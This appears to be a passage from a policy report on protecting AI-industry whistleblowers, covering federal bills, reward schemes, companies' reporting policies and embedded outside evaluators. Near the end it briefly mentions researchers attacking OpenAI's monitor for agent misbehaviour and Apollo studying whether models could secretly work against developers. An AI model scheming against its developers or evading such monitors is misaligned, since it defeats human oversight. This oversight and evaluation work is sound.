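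The proposal most likely to alarm companies is a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum is $50 million per violation, more than twenty times the engineer's award of $2.2 million. That might influence even a very rich company. But the bill applies to nearly every employer that uses AI, so a supermarket chain with revenue of $100 billion could in theory owe $1 billion because one manager punished an employee for complaining about stock-ordering software. Congress could avoid this by restricting the fine to frontier developers.

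Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists largely to protect such reports, so the longer sentence would be available in a typical case. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely on the threat of prosecution to deter managers.

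### Speed and public disclosure

Some of the proposals would strengthen an employee's position soon after she reports. One would presume retaliation if the company punished her within 90 days of her report, unless the company proved otherwise. California has a similar rule. Another would let a court reinstate her while her case continued. The AIR21 procedure already provides for preliminary reinstatement once the Labor Department finds reasonable cause, so this proposal may be less necessary than Gitau and colleagues imply. But the department has to finish its investigation first, and it often misses its deadlines.

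The bill does not protect disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would add this protection where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. They argue that it could substitute for heavier regulation, because companies could develop models freely while employees could still warn the public of a danger.

The proposal's three conditions resemble those in the European directive, but it lacks the directive's requirement that the whistleblower reveal only what is necessary. It excludes classified information, but a model's instructions for making a weapon may not be classified, and an engineer who published them as evidence could do great harm. Adding the European limit would improve the proposal considerably.

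### Employers' objections

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned in June 2025 that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that an employee considers insufficient and "other subjective concerns". It suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope, since the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools, not just developers.

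The bill's text supports the concern about scope. One of its five definitions of AI includes any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Another covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning". The bill excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, but the exclusion does not clearly apply to this second definition. The clause on federal law is just as broad. A programmer who complained about unpaid overtime could argue that her employer broke the law "during the development" of AI and claim double back pay.

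Some of this breadth is useful, because a hospital can endanger patients with an AI system it bought from someone else. But the overtime case has little to do with the bill's purpose, and Congress could exclude it by limiting the clause to violations that concern safety, security or the public. Otherwise the Labor Department, which already struggles with its caseload, would have to handle many ordinary workplace disputes under a law meant for dangerous technology.

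The vagueness objection is weaker for "substantial and specific danger", which courts have interpreted for decades, than for "appropriately respond". Employers and whistleblowers both have an interest in clarifying the second phrase, since a company cannot otherwise be sure that its response was appropriate.

The bill limits the risk to trade secrets by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company, so it would not protect an engineer who passed secrets to a rival. But an employee could report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill does not require them to keep the information confidential. California's attorney general, by contrast, must weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report.

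The bill also leaves the whistleblower exposed, because it protects only a "lawful act" and federal trade secret law grants immunity only for reporting suspected violations of law. If Owen uses confidential test results to report a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that his disclosure was unlawful and so not protected by the bill. The ban on waivers would not settle this, because it overrides contracts but not trade secret law. Congress could address both sides' worries by granting immunity for reports of danger made to an office equipped to keep secrets, much as LawAI proposes.

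### Nineteen months in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House sent its version to the Education and Workforce Committee. In June 2025, 22 groups urged the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, the House committee had still not held a markup to amend the bill and vote on it.

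In June 2026 two sponsors, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons, tried to bypass the committees by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent before senators left to campaign. This procedure avoids a lengthy debate, but a single senator can stop it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The failure therefore does not show that most senators opposed the bill. The Legal 500's account neither names an objector nor gives a reason. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September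 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

If the bill lapses in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will no longer belong to the majority party, but Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Several incoming committee leaders have promised more oversight of AI companies, although that does not commit them to this bill.

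### Other federal bills and the override of state law

Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger AI bill. Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) in April 2026. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals and includes support for AI whistleblowers. It has not had a markup either.

Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft contained whistleblower protections, but it would also have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Its other main provisions, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

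The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Broadband Breakfast's accounts of that bill mention no whistleblower provisions. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but she has not yet released the text.

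The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause overriding state law, so an employee in California could use it alongside SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's original wording does not mention retaliation, which suggests that state bans on retaliation would remain in force. A developer might still argue that SB 53's internal reporting channel, with its monthly updates, is a form of incident reporting that the state can no longer require.

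The indirect effect could be larger. If Congress abolished California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, employees could no longer report violations of it. If the company then broke its framework, Owen would no longer have a claim under California's general whistleblower law. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups therefore asked Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act without replacing state protections. They argued that the act would fulfil its potential only if there were meaningful AI laws whose violation employees could report.

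That argument is strongest if Congress removes state duties without replacing them. If it replaced them with similar federal duties, as the June draft would have done, an employee could report a violation of federal law instead. California's general law already protects such reports, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection to other states and to contractors.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal bill. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised the draft for barring states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, and said it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state powers.

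States may also meet federal resistance without any new law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. The bill also required safety plans and incident reports, so the White House may not have objected to the whistleblower protections.

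## A proposed reward office for AI

California's SB 53, the European directive and the pending federal whistleblower bill all protect people who report dangers at AI companies, but none of them pays for the information. Beri and Baker propose a government office for the AI industry that would. It would take in tips, investigate them, and offer money and protection to the people who sent them. They make ten recommendations to policymakers:

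- pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the fine, much as the SEC does
- set fines high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law
- forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally enforce the ban proactively
- offer witness protection to anyone who receives threats of violence
- accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or a website
- secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' names
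- give the office enough staff and money
- publicise it through press releases and mandatory training
- build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders
- add an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report

Such an office could help enforce domestic AI laws, export controls on AI chips and any future international agreement on AI. Beri and Baker's paper starts from real cases. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical.

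### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73% are American. They include those of John Barnett of Boeing and Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as the size of the organisation and the whistleblower's apparent motives.

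The paper gives a range where its sources did not settle a question. For example, at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the rate is between 57% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
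| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The figure for financial motives probably understates what a reward scheme could do, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them. Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider.

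The sample contains almost nobody who reported a problem without getting attention, and nobody who kept quiet, so it is hard to say what causes people to report. If colleagues who stayed silent felt just as strongly about right and wrong, moral conviction would not explain why some people spoke up. Beri and Baker looked for information about these colleagues but found too little to publish.

The sample also favors famous whistleblowers. A person who tips off the SEC through a lawyer, collects an award and keeps her job is unlikely to appear on Wikipedia. The sample therefore probably understates how many whistleblowers want anonymity, as the researchers acknowledge, and may overstate how many suffer retaliation. It is also small. Four of the 30 people sought anonymity, so the true rate among everyone on the lists could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

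The dataset is better evidence of what whistleblowers go through than of whether a reward office would lead more of them to report wrongdoing. The studies of fraud rewards in finance and health care are more useful for the second question.

### What a share of the fine is worth

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty. If California did the same, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Even the whole penalty would cover only about half of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a whistleblower would receive nothing for reporting a single violation.

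The pending federal proposals have much larger penalties. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills. The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office. The table shows how much whistleblowers would receive if Congress added the SEC's award percentages to the act and the government collected the maximum penalties.

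| Violation | Fine | 10% award | 30% award |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, 7 days | $7 million | $700,000 | $2.1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, 20 days | $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order ignored for 1 day | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |

A violation would have to last seven days for a 30% award to exceed $2 million, and 20 days for a 10% award to reach that amount.

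A whistleblower also has to allow for the chance that she will never be paid. Suppose an engineer sees a 40% chance of losing $2 million in equity, an expected loss of $800,000. Suppose also that the chance of getting the danger fixed is worth $200,000 to her. The expected reward must then be at least $600,000. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of receiving a reward, it must be at least $6 million, which requires a fine of $20 million at the SEC's highest percentage or $60 million at its lowest. Federal daily fines could reach those sums within weeks or months. Under SB 53, the developer would have to commit at least 20 separate violations and pay the maximum fine for each.

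Daily fines also give a whistleblower a reason to wait, since each day of silence could add $300,000 to a 30% award. The SEC reduces awards for people who delay unreasonably. An AI office could go further and base the award only on fines that built up before the whistleblower knew about the violation, plus those from a short period afterward to find a lawyer.

Large fines also matter for deterrence. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model without a required audit. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion to make the violation unprofitable. If a reward office raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough. Good tips can therefore allow smaller fines, but a $1 million fine would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught.

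Beri and Baker cite the economist Yehonatan Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and with the personal cost of reporting. Both are high in AI, so they suggest paying more than 10% to 30% unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. The award should still be smaller than the fine, because otherwise an employee and a company could stage a violation, collect the award and share the profit.

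A reward set as a percentage of penalties also requires a broken rule, so an employee who exposes a dangerous but legal release would get nothing. An employee can easily tell that her company missed a compulsory audit, but if the law only required "adequate" safeguards, the office would have to prove them inadequate over the objections of the company's experts before it could pay her. Percentage rewards would therefore suit a law with large penalties and specific duties, which Congress has not yet passed for frontier AI.

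### Paying without a share of the fine

A fixed payment can come sooner and be easier to predict. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced a three-year pilot that pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health care fraud and some other frauds against the government. Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) explains that the department pays around the time it files or unseals criminal charges, rather than years later, when the case ends. The recipient may still qualify for a larger award later. But payment is discretionary, and $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic.

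An AI office could offer a much larger fixed sum, say $2 million, for a tip that revealed a serious danger, whether or not the company had broken the law. Ten payments a year would cost $20 million, which is little compared with the harm a dangerous model might do. Deciding who has earned a payment would be difficult. The SEC can base its decision on a completed case, but this office would have to judge how serious each danger was, and employees would have a reason to exaggerate.

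Compensation for lost equity, which Ganz and Koch also favour, is less tempting to opportunists because it only replaces what the whistleblower lost. It also works for dangers that break no law, as long as the law protects the report. But the whistleblower has to win a retaliation case before receiving anything.

Fines for retaliation could also go to the employee instead of the state, as Ganz and Koch would ideally like. The revenue-based fine proposed for the federal bill could then bring an employee of a large developer $50 million or more. This would strongly deter retaliation, but the payment would depend on whether the employee was punished, not on what they revealed. An employee whose warning prevented a disaster would get nothing if the employer behaved well, even though a minor complaint could make someone rich if their manager retaliated.

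A fund could help earlier, by paying for a lawyer and living expenses during the case. AIWI, which Koch runs, already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. Its Third Opinion service, which resembles the advice service in Beri and Baker's tenth recommendation, lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. Evidence from unemployment insurance suggests that quick, dependable support encourages people to report. A well-financed fund might therefore do more than a percentage of a fine for employees worried about lawful dangers, since lawful conduct does not lead to fines.

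### Smuggled chips

The law already clearly prohibits chip smuggling and sets a penalty for it. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A warehouse worker who saw someone changing the labels could report it without knowing anything about AI risk.

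Smuggling also involves many people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a whistleblower programme's success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 19% with four people and 79% with 30. Four people at an AI company may know about a secret test result, while a large smuggling operation needs buyers, packers, drivers and bookkeepers.

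Insiders are well placed to give BIS evidence that a company knew about a violation. According to Lawfare, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without such evidence. Lawfare also reports that a violation by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC came to light when TechInsights, an independent research firm, found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei appeared to come from TSMC. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

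Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in the US Senate in April 2025. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected and protect them from retaliation. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act, which was common among the 30 famous whistleblowers.

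The awards could be large. Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A fine equal to one $100 million transaction would produce an award of $10 million to $30 million, several times Kokotajlo's equity. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an IAPS policy brief, predicts that the programme will pay for itself through new penalties.

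Collecting the money may be harder than imposing the fine, because a smuggler's front company can have few assets. Until the Commerce Department acted in mid-November 2026, a loophole also let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor. An employee there who reported such a rental in October might have been describing legal business. Her job would also be hard to protect under American law. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to some informants.

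She might also doubt that the U.S. government wanted to know. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

The Senate unanimously passed an amended version of the bill in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 6322 Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which lists no later action. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress finishes work on one of them. In November lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but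 the four proposals that Lau and colleagues name do not include this reward programme.

Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) warns that reporting an export violation currently brings no automatic reward, anonymity or immunity. A separate Treasury programme can pay for tips about some sanctions violations.

### Secrets, harmless breaches and false tips

Employers could object that rewards would encourage employees to take confidential material for money. An employee might copy thousands of files in the hope that one of them earned an award, or steal a model's weights and claim to be whistleblowing. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) responds that lawmakers can design protections that do not violate trade secrets. For example, a tester could tell the office which document to demand without handing it over herself, and the law could deny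 an award to anyone who took more than she needed. The office would still hold sensitive information about several developers, which would make it a target for spies, so Beri and Baker's recommendation on computer security is more important here than it would be for most tip lines.

Rewards might also draw attention to the wrong violations. If a developer published a required document 20 days late, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act could be $20 million and a 30% award $6 million, even if the delay endangered nobody. Regulators can reduce this problem by imposing small fines for harmless breaches and paying no awards below a minimum. They could also begin by offering rewards only for violations of the few rules that matter most for safety. Beri and Baker also suggest expanding a programme's scope gradually, because companies might use a very generous scheme as an excuse to resist audits.

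They also suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the full reward. Legislators should apply this idea carefully in AI, because developers pay safety testers to find dangers but not to report them to the government. Excluding testers from rewards would remove some of the best witnesses.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to a fine. Suppose the fine is $100 million, and the office fines 60% of companies that break a rule but also, by mistake, 20% of those that comply. On average, a company pays $60 million in fines if it breaks the rule and $20 million if it complies, so complying saves it $40 million in fines. If complying costs $50 million, the company has reason to break the rule. If the office never fined compliant companies, complying would save $60 million in fines,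 and the same company would do better to comply.

Avoiding those mistakes takes staff. The SEC's tip-sifting team has 30 to 50 employees, according to research that Beri and Baker cite. With 40 people and 25,000 tips a year, each employee would have to handle two or three tips every working day. An AI office might receive far fewer, but checking a single one could mean rerunning tests on a model for days. Ganz and Koch therefore want any agency that receives AI reports to have its own technical experts or ready access to some. Congress may not provide them. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

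## Reporting channels inside AI companies

Most whistleblowers tell their employer before anyone else. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 did so, and predicts that the share will be at least as high in AI, where regulators often know far less than the companies do. AI has no reward office to compete with companies for tips, so a worried engineer will probably try her company's own channel first.

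Reporting internally first may also be the riskiest choice. According to AIWI, people who did so account for 95% of the retaliation cases in the SEC's records. This is partly because most people report internally. But if 75% of whistleblowers suffer 95% of the retaliation, their risk is about six times that of people who go straight to the SEC. The two percentages describe different groups, so the real ratio could be quite different. Still, a higher risk is plausible because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

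### What the companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which asks frontier developers to make their whistleblowing policies public. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German non-profit that hosts AIWI, called publication a first step and said companies should then provide evidence that the policies work.

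OpenAI was the first of these five companies to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the controversy over its exit agreements. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs as of late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

The table shows the position at that time. California's SB 53 fills some of the gaps by requiring large developers, whether or not they publish a policy, to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share reports with their directors every quarter.

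| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety framework | No | No, or only in fragments |
| Who may use it? | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Staff and board members, and apparently outside evaluators | Employees | Unknown |
| Can reports be anonymous? | Yes | Yes | SB 53 requires it | SB 53 requires it |
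| Who examines a safety report? | Compliance team, with experts | The executive in charge of the safety framework | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does the board hear? | Sometimes under the policy, quarterly under SB 53 | Quarterly under SB 53 | Quarterly under SB 53 | Quarterly under SB 53 |
| What protection from retaliation does the company promise? | Covers good-faith reports, inside or to authorities | Covers reports about the safety framework | Unknown | Unknown |

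An "unknown" in the table means that outsiders can't read the company's rule, if it has one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has tried to get this information by sending companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index. In its July 2025 answers, xAI confirmed that it had a policy and said the policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That is a weak reason for secrecy, since job applicants might want to read the policy before they join. It also leaves contractors to guess whether anything protects them.

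The index's November 2025 edition has separate indicators for a policy's transparency and its quality. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) credits OpenAI with a public policy covering how staff report, how the company investigates and what it promises about retaliation. Anthropic had not yet published its policy, but it told the institute who was covered, how it kept reports confidential and that it protected external reports. Such answers are better than none, but an employee can't hold her employer to them. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not Meta. Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions, as it had in July.

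### Two routes at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its original three-page policy with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new policy, what happens to a report depends heavily on how the company classifies it.

A tester at OpenAI who thinks the safeguards on a new model are too weak has what the company calls an "AI Safety Concern". She can raise it with colleagues or the Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that lets Compliance reply to her without learning who she is. Compliance then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end there, even if the tester still thinks the decision is wrong. Otherwise, Compliance can take the matter to senior managers, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that none of these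 steps is a formal investigation.

If she reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a test that company policy requires, OpenAI treats this as "Misconduct" and promises to investigate. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the case concerns retaliation, OpenAI may also contact her 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished her. The policy sets no such timeframes for a safety concern, although SB 53 entitles some employees to monthly updates.

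There are sensible reasons for the difference. Safety researchers often disagree about safeguards, and treating each disagreement as an accusation would make them less willing to argue. But the lighter route covers dangers that break no rule, and those are the cases where the law helps employees least. An employee who thinks the company has broken its published safety framework should say so explicitly, because SB 53 makes that illegal. OpenAI lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern, but it also counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct.

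In its policy, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who works for the company for raising any safety concern in good faith. This would cover Owen, the hypothetical pre-training engineer whom SB 53 probably leaves out, if he worked there. He could also report to Congress, a regulator or California's attorney general without telling OpenAI first. Outside the EU, the policy does not extend the same promise to people who report to journalists, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. A separate statement, OpenAI (2026), adds that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

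Owen might not be able to enforce the promise. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly, and that American employment contracts usually preserve the employer's freedom to dismiss. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exclusion is fair to managers, but Figure AI and Pfizer also cited poor performance when they dismissed employees who had raised concerns. Without a statute to rely on, Owen would be asking the company to find that it had broken its own promise.

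OpenAI gives its European staff more protection. An appendix for the EU covers job applicants, former employees and suppliers, requires consent before anyone shares a whistleblower's identity, and acknowledges that the law sometimes protects public disclosure. OpenAI could offer the same terms in California, but no law requires it to.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. It judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision. AIWI's main remaining complaints are that employees cannot appeal, that the Compliance team's independence from executives is unclear, and that the policy does not mention several SB 53 duties, such as quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may perform those duties anyway.

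AIWI still considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* was more sceptical and questioned how much of the policy was public relations, given the scandal that preceded it. OpenAI's motive matters less than whether the channel works, and a policy document can't establish whether it does.

### Anthropic's partial policy

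Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. It may not cover an employee's concern that the framework itself is too weak. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, deal with fraud, harassment and other misconduct.

Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for many employers. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about him go to the company's president. Kaplan would understand a technical complaint better than most compliance lawyers, but he would be judging complaints about a framework he is responsible for. A junior employee might reasonably hesitate to report that a founder's project is failing,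 even anonymously.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The praise is a little generous, because SB 53 was about to take effect and would require an internal reporting channel, though not a public policy. Anthropic also made a more unusual commitment to monitor how well the policy works and to have people inside and outside the company review it.

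### Why more reports can be a good sign

AIWI states on its campaign page that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust their whistleblowing policies". It gives no sample size or percentages there, so the claim is a reason to run a proper survey but doesn't show how common the problem is. A useful survey would ask staff at each company whether they could find the policy, whether they would use it for a serious safety concern, and what they thought had happened to the last person who used it.

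Companies could also publish figures on how often people use their channels and what happens as a result. *Call on AI companies*, a post supporting the campaign, noted in 2025 that no major AI company did this. Anthropic had informally shared some information about usage when METR reviewed its safety framework.

The best-known evidence suggests that a high number of internal reports is a good sign, though executives may fear that it would look bad. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's records to compare American companies and found that those whose staff made more internal reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

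Suppose two developers each have 100 safety problems a year, and staff report 60 of them at the first company and 10 at the second. The second company's board sees a much shorter list and may conclude that its company is safer, but managers there are unaware of 90 problems, compared with 40 at the first.

The finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. The study also covers ordinary businesses, where most complaints concern matters such as harassment or expenses. A hotline manager can check these more easily than a claim that a model is dangerous. A rise in reports sometimes just means that there are more problems. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, inspectors were worried by an increase in reports to the regulator, which suggested that workers had stopped trusting their managers.

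A count of reports needs to be read alongside other figures. AIWI suggests the share of reports that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers were with the process. If a company received 60 reports and 55 were anonymous, its staff would know about the channel but would not trust their managers much. The share of reports that led to a change would also be useful, because one of the main reasons employees stay silent is that they believe nothing will happen.

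### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have recently begun to let third-party evaluators work inside their offices, where the evaluators can learn what employees know without anyone filing a complaint. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but also warns that employees may censor themselves.

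METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes furthest. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, calls this "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

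Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' internal design remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

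Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The main exception is model architecture.

METR has already revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting that would otherwise have needed a whistleblower. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An employee who noticed the difference would have faced a hard decision,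 since the public sentence was arguably true and she could have lost her job for exposing it. METR could publish the comparison without any employee taking that risk.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its own estimate in November. Readers learn what METR concluded and that it objected to an earlier description, but they have to trust its judgment about the redacted evidence.

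OpenAI began with a smaller experiment. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. They published the results on 22 October 2026. OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

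In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to study whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

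Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Apollo can report the warning if it finds it in the logs. But if the managers dismissed the warning in an unrecorded meeting, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report that. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and it may protect the engineer too, because a published remark could identify her. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish information that only a person can supply.

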